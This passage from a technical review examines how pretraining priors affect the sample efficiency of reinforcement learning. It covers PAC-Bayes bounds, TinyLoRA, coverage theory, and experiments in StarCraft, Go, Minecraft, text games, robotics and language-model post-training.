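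Real training may therefore depend more on when developers stop it than on the penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping once the policy has moved a certain distance. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their account does not explain why reward during training rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

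### Training examples and the size of a change

A policy can do well on its training problems by luck, particularly if training chose it from a huge number of possible policies. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") limit how much of its success can be luck. Before training, one assigns a prior probability P(h) to every possible update h. In a simple version of the bound, the following holds for all updates at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

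true success rate ≥ training success rate − √{[ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)] / 2m},

where m is the number of training problems, drawn independently from the same source as the problems the policy will face later. The term ln(1/P(h)) is the KL divergence from the prior to a distribution that puts all its weight on h.

The reasoning behind it is short. For one update fixed in advance, the chance that its training success rate exceeds its true rate by ε or more is at most exp(−2mε²). Allow each update a failure probability of P(h) × δ, so that the total is at most δ, and solve for ε. Rearranging the result gives the number of problems that guarantees a margin of ε:

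m = [KL + ln(1/δ)] / 2ε².

The number of examples thus grows in proportion to the distance from the prior. For a margin of five percentage points and 95% confidence, it works out as follows:

| Update | Size | Training problems that guarantee the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of 1 in 1,000 | 10 bits | about 2,000 |
| Prior probability of 1 in 50¹⁰ | 56 bits | about 8,400 |
| 13 numbers of 16 bits each | 208 bits | about 29,000 |
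| All 7.6 billion weights, 16 bits each | 122 billion bits | about 17 trillion |

These numbers of problems are sufficient, but large networks often generalize from far fewer. The last row treats every digit of every weight as a free choice, though most of those digits probably hardly matter. A useful guarantee for a large model requires showing that its training amounted to a small change.

### Thirteen trained numbers

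Morris and colleagues tested how small the change can be. Their method, TinyLoRA, leaves each weight matrix W of a pretrained model fixed and adds a correction:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from W and give the directions in which W has the strongest effect. The matrices P are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the numbers v. Different layers can share the same v, so 13 numbers, or 26 bytes, can adjust the entire model.

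With reinforcement learning on 7,500 mathematical word problems from a dataset called GSM8K, 13 numbers brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% accuracy. How much of an improvement this was is unclear, since Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's accuracy as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another. Results on harder tests, after training on 8,523 difficult problems, leave more room for improvement. The scores are percentages:

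| Numbers trained | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| all 7.6 billion | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

Training 13 numbers gave about two thirds of the average gain from training the whole model, and training 196 gave 87%. The first and last rows come from an earlier study, so differences in testing may explain some of the gap between rows.

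Supervised fine-tuning did much worse at this size, reaching 83% on GSM8K with 13 trained numbers and 84% with 120, compared with 91% and 95% for reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues attribute the gap to the number of bits the model has to store. A written solution contains far more information than a pass-or-fail grade, but nothing in it separates what makes it correct from incidental wording, so the model has to fit both, which takes more capacity than 13 numbers provide.

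Finding this small update still took 90,000 rollouts (three passes through 7,500 problems, with four answers per problem in each pass). The rewards from those rollouts could have carried up to 90,000 bits of information, while the update holds 208. A change that is small relative to the prior can therefore still take many attempts to find.

The simplest explanation for the result, which Morris and colleagues suggest, is that the model could already do the mathematics and training mostly changed its style, for example by making its answers longer. They also report that Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data contained similar problems. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers than smaller ones. These results all come from mathematics and may not hold for other subjects.

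Intrinsic dimension, a measure that Li and colleagues developed in 2018, is the smallest number of adjustable directions in which training can still reach a chosen level of performance. In principle, its value for an agent learning Pong from pixels, from scratch, could be compared with the 13 numbers above. The Pong agent would have to learn to find the ball and the paddle within those directions, while TinyLoRA's directions come from weights that pretraining had already shaped. But the tasks also differ, so a higher value for Pong would not isolate the effect of the prior. Small policies are also possible without pretraining. Morris and colleagues cite earlier work in which policies with six neurons played some Atari games adequately, though each neuron can have many weights.

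*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) derives guarantees from small updates. A bound is non-vacuous if it guarantees more than is trivially true. For 208 bits and 7,500 problems, the simple formula above gives a margin of about ten percentage points. For all 7.6 billion weights, the margin is more than 100 points, so the bound guarantees nothing. The paper uses a somewhat more complicated bound because a language model samples its answers, so its results can depend on luck in the sampling as well as in the choice of training problems.

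The researchers first used reinforcement learning to train a model with a much larger set of adjustable weights. This model then acted as the teacher for a TinyLoRA version, which wrote its own answers and learned to match the teacher's probabilities token by token. Finally, they rounded the trained numbers to save space. The resulting models kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9% to 51% above the base model's and within 6% to 11% of what the trained models achieved.

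The penalty in the PAC-Bayes bound depends only on the final update, so the teacher could use any number of rollouts to find it without affecting the guarantee. The bound's prior assigns probabilities to weight updates, unlike a starting policy, which assigns them to answers. Pretraining helps here by making a short update enough.

### Coverage and the two costs of exploration

The cost in rollouts depends on coverage, the degree to which the starting policy gives good behavior a reasonable chance. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it by the largest ratio

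C = max π\*(y | x) / π₀(y | x),

over all prompts x and answers y, where π\* is the best policy for the KL-penalized objective. C is roughly the number of answers one has to draw from the starting model before a good one turns up. If a single good answer has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 and π\* nearly always gives it, C is close to 1,000.

Foster and colleagues separate the number of rewards an algorithm requests from the number of answers it samples, which is roughly the difference between feedback and experience. A simple algorithm that requests a reward for whatever its current policy produces can need more rewards as C grows. An existing algorithm that explores more deliberately needs only about d²/ε² rewards, however poor the starting model is, where d is the number of features describing each answer and ε is the allowed error.

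Sampling has no such escape. They prove that unless an algorithm requests rewards for a large share of all possible answers, it may have to draw at least about

min{C, exp(R/β)}

samples, where R is the largest possible reward. The proof hides one good answer that the starting model rarely gives. An algorithm can search through possible settings of the policy until it finds one that produces the answer, which takes exponentially many samples in d, or it can draw from the starting model until the answer appears, which takes about C.

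They also present an algorithm that limits both the number of samples and the number of ratings. It draws many pairs of answers from the starting model but requests rewards only for pairs whose features differ enough from those already rated. Drawing more samples therefore doesn't necessarily require more ratings. The number of samples grows polynomially with C, so the algorithm is practical when coverage is good.

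The same division appeared in the robotics experiments, where learning a backflip took few comparisons and a lot of practice. But the theorem assumes that a fixed set of features already describes the answers and that the reward is a weighted sum of those features. This is like training only the last layer of a pretrained network. An agent that starts with random weights also has to learn its features, so the theorem does not show that an agent without a prior can learn from little feedback.

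### How pretraining produces coverage

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, examine why training a model to predict text should give good answers a reasonable probability. They use a more detailed measure than a single worst-case ratio. Draw an answer y from a distribution π that represents good data, and let π̂ be the pretrained model. The measure is

Cov_N = probability that π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N.

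Cov_N is the fraction of answers in the data that the model produces at least N times less often than they occur there, so a low value means good coverage. Chen and colleagues prove that it governs best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers and an automatic check picks the best. If the good data contain correct answers reasonably often and Cov_N is small, N attempts will usually include a correct one.

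A bound based on the usual training loss gives a much higher estimate of the attempts needed. If the KL divergence between the data and the model is K, then about exp(K/ε) attempts are enough to reduce the failure rate to ε. For K = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is about 22,000. But divergence tends to accumulate over a long answer. If each of 1,000 tokens contributes 0.01, K reaches 10 and the estimate rises to e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³.

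Pretrained models do better than this because of how their training penalizes mistakes. If a model gives a training text N times too little probability, its loss on that text rises by log N. A model that often made this mistake would fit the data noticeably worse than an available alternative, so training would not produce it. A pretrained model can still be slightly wrong about many tokens, which raises K without making any good answer very rare.

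Chen and colleagues found that, in small models trained to reason about graphs, the final KL divergence rose in proportion to the length of the required answers, while coverage stayed about the same. Coverage sometimes got worse late in training even though the divergence was still improving. So a model with a lower prediction loss is not always a better starting point for reinforcement learning.

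The theory assumes that some available model matches the training data exactly and that the data contain good answers to the later task, so it gives no reason to expect coverage of behavior that is missing from the pretraining text. The proof that coverage is necessary applies only to best-of-N sampling. For the reinforcement-learning methods that developers use to train reasoning models, Chen and colleagues say that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary. Experiments described later test the connection more directly by setting the prior probability of a target behavior.

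### The base model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu do analyze reinforcement learning itself, in a model where each problem has exactly one correct answer. They assume that the correct next token always scores higher than the others by at least a margin γ under some setting of the weights. If the base model gives the correct answer a probability of α, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm can bring the error down to ε with a number of reward checks that grows roughly as

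(1/α + 1/ε) / γ².

The data needed grows polynomially with the answer's length N if α, the model's chance of producing the right answer, shrinks no faster than an inverse power of N. Training is quite feasible for a model that finds the right answer once in 1,000 attempts. If the model does no better than choosing randomly among k tokens at each step, 1/α is kᴺ and the data needed grows exponentially with N.

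They call this limit the base model barrier. Pretraining on n examples with a suitable algorithm leaves an average error of about 1/(γ²n). In the worst case, the remaining errors are on problems where the model does no better than guessing, so reinforcement learning needs exponentially many reward checks to reduce the error much further. A different pretraining algorithm does not help then, but giving rewards after each token does, because the model needs only a reasonable chance of getting the next token right.

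In a simulation with 128-token answers and 32 choices per token, four of the 32 groups of problems started with a success probability below 10⁻¹². Training with a reward at the end of each answer used about 4 million attempts and made no progress on those four groups. Training with a reward after each token raised their success rate.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu found a similar pattern in real models. They sampled 64 answers to each MATH500 problem from Qwen3-8B and 64 from its base model. Post-training made correct answers more likely on many problems, but on some problems neither model ever answered correctly. Sixty-four attempts are too few to distinguish a success rate of zero from one in 1,000, though, and the theory predicts that these two cases require very different amounts of data.

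In Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's model, unlike that of Foster and colleagues, a poor prior also increases the number of rewards an algorithm needs. This appears to be because wrong answers provide less information. Every wrong answer gets a reward of zero, even if it is only one token off. Foster and colleagues instead assume graded rewards that depend on shared features, so the scores of mediocre answers help to locate a good one.

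AlphaZero shows that an agent starting from random play does not always need an exponential amount of data, even when the only reward comes at the end of a game. Many different games of chess end in a win, AlphaZero's search added guidance on every move, and self-play made it as likely to win as to lose. If the untrained network had played Stockfish instead, it would have lost practically every game and learned almost nothing from the results.

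## The same game learned with and without a prior

AlphaZero and AlphaStar played different games, so we can't tell from their training totals how much AlphaStar gained from human replays. A better test keeps the game and the amount of practice fixed and changes only the prior. Researchers have come close to this in StarCraft, Go, Minecraft, text games and robotics. In some tests, the agent with a prior succeeded while the agent without one learned almost nothing. In others, the prior made little difference, and in Go, the program that never saw a human game ended up stronger.

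### Human games in AlphaStar

Vinyals and colleagues trained several versions of AlphaStar that differed in how they used human games. They used one map and one of the game's three races for both players, and limited reinforcement learning to 10 billion steps. At one step every 0.37 seconds, that is about 117 years of play, roughly a tenth of what each agent in the full project used.

They rated the versions on the Elo scale, which chess players also use. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

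1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

or 64% for a lead of 100 points and 91% for a lead of 400. A bot that never acts has a rating of zero here. The game's own "very easy" bot came out at 418 and its "elite" bot at 603.

| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None, reinforcement learning only | 149 |
| Imitation only, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
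| The same, with a penalty for moving away from the imitation policy | 1,400 |
| The same, with strategies taken from human games | 1,540 |

After more than a century of play without human data, AlphaStar was still worse than the very easy bot, with an expected score of about 18% against it. The imitation agent, which had no practice of its own, was rated 787 points higher, enough to win about 99% of games between the two. These percentages are approximate because they are calculated from ratings, and a single rating can't show that one StarCraft strategy may beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. But the same calculation gives the imitation agent 87% against the elite bot, which matches what Vinyals and colleagues measured before they fine-tuned it on the wins of strong players. After fine-tuning, they measured 96%.

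The last three rows show how much the gain from practice depended on the prior. Ten billion steps of reinforcement learning added 84 points when the agent used the imitation policy only as a starting point, 464 with the penalty, and 604 with both the penalty and the human strategies.

Vinyals and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that fights well with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it uses them clumsily and loses, so reinforcement learning makes it build them less often. Soon it never builds them and cannot learn to use them. The imitation policy includes aircraft at the start, but training removes them before they become useful. Self-play makes this worse because the opponents are copies of the agent. Once the agent stops building aircraft, so do its opponents, and it no longer learns to defend against aircraft.

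The penalty discourages the agent from abandoning anything that human players do, so it still builds aircraft in some games. In the terms of the previous section, the penalty preserves coverage while the policy changes. The human strategies go further by making the agent practice plans that it would not have chosen by itself. From each replay, the developers extracted the first 20 buildings and units that the player made and a list of everything that appeared later. During training they gave the agent one of these plans at random and sometimes rewarded it for following the plan.

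This experiment measures the prior's effect imperfectly. The plans changed the reward as well as the policy, so the last 140 points are not purely due to a better prior. The only other reward was for the result of the match, whereas OpenAI Five had hand-written rewards for intermediate events. An AlphaStar with such rewards and no human games might have done much better than 149. The ratings also don't show how much less data the agent needed because of the prior. Vinyals and colleagues did not report how many steps the agent without human games would have needed to reach 936, and it might never have got there.

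### Go without human games

In Go, DeepMind found the opposite. The original AlphaGo learned to imitate human moves before it practiced, while AlphaGo Zero started from random weights and played only itself. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that defeated the champion Lee Sedol, 100 games to 0. It took 21 days to match AlphaGo Master, a stronger program that had also started from human games. After 40 days, it beat Master 89 games to 11.

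AlphaGo Master is the more useful comparison because it was nearly the same as AlphaGo Zero, except that it started by learning from human games. It improved faster at first but finished weaker. The human games reduced the practice it needed to reach a strong level of play, but then stopped helping and may even have held it back.

AlphaGo Zero didn't need human games because it had the exact rules and used them to search. As in AlphaZero, the network learned to prefer the moves that the search found, which made the next search better. Even a poor network can learn reliably from the search near the end of a game, where the search can reach finished positions and the rules determine who has won. What the network learns there can then spread to earlier positions.

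The original AlphaGo used its imitation network to choose which moves the search examined first. AlphaGo Zero used the results of earlier searches instead. Starting from human play could be a handicap in the long run, perhaps because a search that begins with the moves people favor will spend less time on good moves that people rarely play.

AlphaStar did not use search. Its developers say their approach avoids the problems that search has when a program's model of the game is imperfect. StarCraft players also can't see much of what their opponent is doing, and they have vastly more choices at each step than Go players, who have at most 362. Human replays had to supply the good candidate moves that search supplied in Go. The replays may also have limited AlphaStar's final strength, but a test that stops after 10 billion steps would not reveal such a limit.

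### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft players have to make tools in a fixed order. They need wood to make a wooden pickaxe, that pickaxe to mine stone, and so on up to diamond. A skilled player can take more than 20 minutes to make a diamond tool. Twenty minutes is 24,000 actions for an agent that controls the mouse and keyboard 20 times a second.

Random play fails at the first step, breaking a log by hand, which takes about three seconds of holding down one button, or 60 actions in a row. An agent that pressed the button at random half the time would manage this about once in 10¹⁸ attempts.

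Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, got a prior from online videos of people playing. These videos show the screen but not the player's key presses, so the researchers recorded a small amount of play with the key presses and trained a network to infer each action from the surrounding frames. They used that network to label a huge collection of videos, then trained a second network to imitate the labeled play.

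The imitation policy could already do some things in the game, and reinforcement learning could improve it. Baker and colleagues report that this combination learned tasks that reinforcement learning could not learn from scratch. They were the first to report agents that could craft diamond tools. Like AlphaStar, their agent had an extra term in its training objective to limit forgetting.

"Could not learn" applies only to their algorithm and controls. DreamerV3, which learns to predict what will happen in the game and practices inside those predictions, later collected diamonds starting from random weights and without human recordings. But it had simpler controls, with crafting as a single action, and its developers made blocks break faster, which removed the problem of holding a button for 60 steps. It also only had to find a diamond, not make a tool from one. Comparing the two results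 therefore does not show how much the video prior helps.

Dreamer 4, from 2025, collected diamonds without practicing in the game. It learned a model of the game from recordings of human play and did its reinforcement learning inside that model. DreamerV3 used no prior data, so either prior data or experience in the real game can be enough for at least some version of the task.

### Language models that suggest actions

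A language model may know that a salad needs chopped lettuce even if it has never played a cooking game. Yan, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Model Priors*, used this knowledge without retraining the language model. At each step, their agent does the following:

1. It describes the situation in text and samples five suggested actions from the language model.
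2. A smaller network estimates the future reward Q that each suggestion will bring.
3. The agent picks one of the suggestions with a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where α controls how often it takes a lower-rated one.

Only the network that estimates Q learns from play. With enough suggestions, the probability of choosing an action approaches the language model's probability for it multiplied by exp(Q/α), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. This distribution is the optimum of the KL-penalized objective from the previous section, with the language model as the prior.

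The clearest measurement comes from a text version of the cooking game Overcooked, in which the agent has to deliver a salad. The agents learned only from recorded steps of play, without practicing. A standard method scored 0.32 with 1,000 recorded steps and no better with 12,000, having learned to chop the vegetables but not to deliver the dish. With 24,000 steps it scored 1.33. When restricted to the language model's suggestions, the same method scored 1.01 with 1,000 steps and 1.19 with 4,000. The prior therefore cut the data needed to deliver a salad by a factor of between 12 and 24. Yan and colleagues report a saving of at least 90%.

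The game allows at most eight actions at a time, and the language model cuts them to five. This helps a method that learns from recordings, because it has to estimate the value of actions that the recordings rarely contain and tends to overrate them. If the language model never suggests those actions, the errors do no harm. An agent that practices for itself benefits because it needs less exploration. If the right action is always among the five, an agent choosing at random is about 110 times as likely to make ten correct choices in a row as it would be with all eight.

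A prior can evidently be useful before it is good enough to act on directly. The language model could not solve the salad task alone. In ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks with up to 50 possible actions, the learned estimates raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 19% to 62% on training tasks. On new tasks, the same estimates raised it from 4% to 38%.

The salad result probably overstates how much data a prior saves in general. A small pretrained language model that simply imitated the recordings scored 0.57 with 1,000 steps and 0.91 with 4,000, so the recordings contained plenty of useful play that the standard method failed to learn from. The actions are also short English phrases, the form in which a language model's knowledge is easiest to use.

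Xiong, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *PriorZero*, tested a similar idea against a stronger opponent. Their starting point was UniZero, an agent that learns a model of its environment and searches with it. They changed only the first level of the search, where the probability of considering an action a became

P(a) = ½ · (UniZero's own probability) + ½ · (the language model's probability).

Deeper in the search, positions exist only as the network's internal states, which the language model cannot read. In the text adventure Zork, UniZero's policy favored going north into a closet that the agent had already entered and left several times. The language model favored going west toward the hallway, and mixing the two preferences broke the loop.

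The agent with the prior reached high scores much sooner in two of four text adventures. In another, *Detective*, UniZero learned faster at first but fell behind later. Xiong and colleagues present these results as learning curves and don't state how many steps the prior saved.

On 18 levels of BabyAI, the grid world described earlier, the prior raised the average score only from 0.79 to 0.82. One level, where UniZero learned nothing useful and the agent with the prior scored 0.96, accounts for more than the whole difference, so UniZero must have been slightly ahead on average on the other 17. This version of BabyAI gives the agent a description of each object and ready-made actions such as going to a particular ball, so it already provides most of what a prior could contribute.

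Keeping the language model fixed helped early in training but limited the agent later, much as starting from human play seems to have done in Go. Xiong and colleagues got the best results by also training the language model, but only after the agent's estimates of future reward were reasonably accurate. When they trained both from the beginning, performance on Zork collapsed. They ran each of these failed variants only once.

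### An hour with a robot arm

Practice on a physical robot is slow, so a prior is more useful there than in a simulator. In *Reinforcement Learning with Foundation Priors* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a robot arm had up to an hour to learn each of five tasks, such as opening a door, unscrewing a bottle cap and watering plants. Standard reinforcement learning with hand-written rewards never succeeded. A program written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, succeeded in 22% of trials without any learning. Reinforcement learning guided by that program reached 86% after 40 to 115 attempts per task.

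The program got the arm to roughly the right place, and practice corrected its mistakes. For example, the program tended to pull on the door before gripping the handle, and the trained agent learned to grip the handle first.

Not all of the difference between 0% and 86% comes from knowing what to do. GPT-4V also judged whether each attempt had succeeded, and another pretrained model estimated from camera images whether the arm was getting closer to the goal. The agent received a reward of

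γV(s′) − V(s)

for moving from situation s to s′, where V is that estimate. The researchers added this to a heavily weighted reward for success, so the pretrained models provided guidance at every step as well as at the end. In addition, GPT-4V's program could call ready-made skills for moving, grasping and turning, and the agent imitated its own successful attempts. Ye and colleagues evaluated each task with only ten trials.

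The same approach reached 100% success on seven of eight simulated Meta-World tasks within 100,000 frames. It did better than methods that had hand-written rewards and a million frames. But for these tasks the researchers had to fine-tune the model behind the policy prior on ten example videos per task, so the prior included some demonstrations.

### How fine-tuning destroys a prior

An agent can also lose a prior before using it. In *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot arm on a sequence of four tasks: hammering in a nail, pushing an object, pulling a peg out of a wall, and pushing an object around a wall. Their pretrained policy could already do the last two, but with ordinary fine-tuning it learned the sequence no faster than a policy trained from scratch.

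The arm has to finish the first two tasks before it reaches the others. While it practices hammering, training changes weights that the later skills also depend on, and nothing in its current experience corrects the damage. After 100,000 steps, its success at pushing an object around the wall had fallen to zero. When the arm could reach that stage, it had to relearn the skill, and it learned a different way of doing it.

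This does not usually happen in supervised fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, because examples of every kind keep appearing. In reinforcement learning, the agent's current abilities determine what it sees. A prior is therefore at particular risk in long tasks, which are also where it should save the most practice.

The remedy is to penalize the policy π for moving away from the pretrained policy π₀, by adding the average of

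KL(π₀(s) ‖ π(s))

over some set of situations s. The choice of situations matters a great deal. When the researchers used stored situations from pretraining, the arm completed all four tasks in 80% of episodes. If they instead used the situations that the arm was currently in, the method failed completely, because it forced the arm to copy the pretrained policy on hammering, which that policy had never learned.

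In NetHack, a dungeon game with randomly generated levels, the second option worked best. The pretrained policy imitated AutoAscend, a hand-written bot, and scored about 5,000 points. It had learned something about every part of the game but rarely left the first level. Ordinary fine-tuning made it worse, and it did not recover. With the penalty on current situations, it passed 10,000 points, which Wołczyk and colleagues report as a record for neural networks on that version of the task. AlphaStar used the same kind of penalty, and its imitation policy had also learned from complete games.

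Even in NetHack, the penalty on current situations did not preserve every skill. The agent did not reach the game's box-pushing puzzles early in training, so its skill at them faded. Solving these puzzles brings no immediate points but unlocks equipment that matters later. Rehearsing stored examples preserved the agent's puzzle-solving skill but gave a lower total score.

Wołczyk and colleagues also warn that holding on to a weak prior can stop an agent from improving. They tested only networks with fewer than a billion weights, so it is unclear how severe the problem is in large language models.

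### When pretrained value estimates do not help

Pretraining can also fail to help because it teaches an agent the wrong thing. Many agents have two parts, a policy that chooses actions and a Q-function that estimates the future reward of each action. In *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (Dong, Polonsky and colleagues, 2026), every agent began with the same kind of pretrained policy, learned from 10 to 100 demonstrations of a robot task. Some also had a pretrained Q-function, while others started with a random one.

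Across six tasks, pretraining the Q-function brought little or no improvement, and on several it slowed learning. Any early lead it gave disappeared. The results were similar with a second algorithm, and when the researchers updated the networks 20 times for every step of practice.

The pretrained Q-function estimates how much reward will follow an action if the old policy chooses all later actions. Fine-tuning requires an estimate of the reward under the improved policy. Dong and colleagues found that the two differ even when the old policy already succeeded nearly every time. A single policy also tends to do almost the same thing each time it is in the same situation, so its recorded play contains little evidence about the alternatives. The Q-function therefore captures how good a situation is, but not which action would be best in it.

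To fix this, they trained several policies on the same demonstrations and let each collect some play before fine-tuning began. The policies made different choices, so the Q-function could be trained to compare them. Performance averaged 1.26 times that of ordinary Q-function pretraining. Using more policies generally helped even when the total amount of play stayed the same, so the improvement came from the variety.

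Results for language models suggest the opposite. *Le Critique* (2026), which trains value functions for language-model reinforcement learning, cites several earlier works in which longer pretraining of such functions helped significantly. Dong and colleagues studied small robot policies and algorithms that reuse old experience, so their finding may not apply to language models.

### When the effect is large

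The table gives the measured effect in each case. The rows use different scales and cannot be ranked against one another.

| Task and prior | Without the prior | With the prior |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II, human games, 10 billion steps | Elo 149 | Elo 1,020 as a starting point, 1,540 with every use of human games |
| Go, human games, final strength | AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games | AlphaGo Master won 11 |
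| Minecraft diamond tools, imitation of videos | not learned | learned |
| Overcooked salad, language model's suggestions | between 12,000 and 24,000 recorded steps | about 1,000 |
| BabyAI, language model's suggestions in search | average score 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Five real robot tasks, several pretrained models, up to one hour | 0% success | 86% |
| Four robot tasks in sequence, policy trained on two of them | about the same as ordinary fine-tuning | 80% success when training preserved the prior |
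| Six robot tasks, pretrained Q-function only | about the same or better | little or no gain |

As the theory predicts, the effect is largest where an untrained agent hardly ever reaches a reward, as in StarCraft, Minecraft and the robot arm. It shrinks when something else points the agent toward good actions, such as search with exact rules in Go or ready-made actions in BabyAI. It also depends on the level of play at which agents are compared. Human games would have seemed to save a lot of training on the way to strong amateur Go, but they saved none by AlphaGo Zero's final level.

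Preserving the prior during training can matter as much as having it. Agents that started from a good policy, with nothing to preserve it, gained 84 points from practice in StarCraft, got worse in NetHack, and learned no faster than from scratch in the robot sequence. The same starting policies helped far more when a penalty kept training from erasing them. Results that show a small benefit from pretraining therefore call for caution, because the training method may have erased the benefit.

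All these tests measure competence, such as winning or completing a task, and none compares how easily equally skilled agents adopt a new style.

The savings also exclude the data used to learn the prior. The NetHack policy learned from 115 billion recorded steps of a bot's play, more than the roughly 95 billion steps of fresh experience each AlphaStar agent trained on.

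## Language models given more or less pretraining before reinforcement learning

The StarCraft and Minecraft experiments compared agents that had a prior with agents that had none. With language models, researchers can also vary the strength of the prior, either by setting how likely a behavior is at the start or by stopping pretraining early. Reinforcement learning can work even when the initial success rate is below 1%, but it does nothing if the model never succeeds. Models with more pretraining improve faster and reach a higher level.

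### Setting the starting probability

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce a 14-word movie quote about life and a box of chocolates. Language models already have the skill to write it, so this is close to pure behavior shaping. The model earned a reward only if its answer contained the exact quote. Before this training, the researchers raised the probability of the quote in some copies by fine-tuning them on movie quotes, with the target making up a fifth of the examples, and lowered it to zero in others by training against the quote. They estimated each probability from 10,000 answers.

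| Model | Unmodified, before | Unmodified, after | Fine-tuned on the quote, before | Fine-tuned on the quote, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |

Qwen2-7B initially gave the quote about once in 28 attempts. It went 40 training steps without improving and then learned the quote almost perfectly. Qwen3-8B, the largest of the four, never produced the quote and learned nothing, so a larger model does not make up for missing coverage. The copies trained against the quote also never produced it.

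Clay and colleagues describe Qwen3-1.7B's training as a complete failure, although the rate at which the model produced the quote rose from 0.48% to 10%. At the initial rate, it should produce the quote about once in 200 attempts, so a longer run might well have succeeded. The measured rates of zero are also uncertain, because 10,000 answers can't distinguish a probability of zero from one in 100,000.

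Another version of the reward gave partial credit for answers close to the quote, based on how many edits would turn one into the other. With this reward, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50%. Partial credit made the final result worse for the copy that already gave the quote often, probably because a near miss earned almost as much as an exact match.

They repeated the comparison on a 2025 AIME problem that involves counting the pairs of whole numbers that satisfy an equation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved it in 3.9% of attempts. Rewarding only the correct final answer raised this to 10.2%. When a second language model also gave credit for each of five intermediate results, the rate reached 92.2%, slightly higher than the rate for a copy first trained on the correct solution.

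Clay and colleagues show that partial credit makes a rare behavior much easier to reach. They conclude more broadly that a sufficiently informative reward can teach behavior that the prior hardly contains, but their successes started from 0.5% and 3.9%. A copy that started at 0% on the AIME problem learned to earn partial credit but never gave the right answer. As with other rewards for partial progress, someone also had to know in advance which results deserved credit.

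### Knowing the steps without the solution

A model may be able to do every step of a task and still never complete it. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, proposes predicting the outcome of reinforcement learning from two measurements of the starting model: how often it produces a complete solution, and how reliably it does each step in isolation. If both are high, training only has to make the solutions it already produces more frequent. If the model can do the steps but rarely combines them, it may need examples that combine them or rewards for partial progress. If it can't do some of the steps, it needs more supervised training first.

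Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. Rotation moves the first digit to the end, and addition adds three to the first digit, ignoring any carry. Each problem required two to four operations, with at least one of each kind, and only a fully correct solution earned a reward. Three small models received different supervised training and then the same reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded before and after reinforcement learning.

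| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Rotation, then 100 combined examples | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Rotation, then 300 combined examples | 0.3 → 17.2 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 0.5 → 39.9 |
| Both operations, never combined | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 0 |
| Both operations, then 100 combined examples | 6.4 → 45.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 4.6 → 31.1 |
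| Both operations, then 300 combined examples | 75.1 → 98.8 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

Before reinforcement learning, each version of each model made 64 attempts at each of 150 test problems. Nine of the 18 versions solved at least one problem, and all nine later improved. The other nine solved none, and eight of them learned nothing. Whether a version solved any problems beforehand therefore correctly predicted, in 17 of the 18 cases, whether training would help.

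The exception was the Gemma model that had learned both operations separately. It had solved none of the test problems, but Qu found that it solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of those six only once, it succeeded about once in 21,000 attempts overall. Those six were presumably much easier for it than the rest. What it learned from them carried over, so a model can start learning from a few problems even when its average success rate is close to zero.

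Measuring the component steps added little to the prediction. All three models that had learned both operations performed each almost perfectly on its own, but two never learned to combine the operations. The models that saw addition only within the 300 combined examples failed at addition alone but still improved. Qu therefore does not claim that this measurement improves the forecast. Knowing the components did make later examples more effective. After the same 100 combined examples, models that knew both operations succeeded in 5% to 55% of attempts, while those that knew only rotation never succeeded.

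### Reinforcement learning on early checkpoints

Pretraining can raise the chance of success on many tasks at once, without anyone choosing those tasks in advance. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) examined how much pretraining reinforcement learning needs. They pretrained a model with 1 billion weights on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and saved checkpoints along the way. They then trained these checkpoints directly by reinforcement learning on grade-school word problems, checking the final answers automatically.

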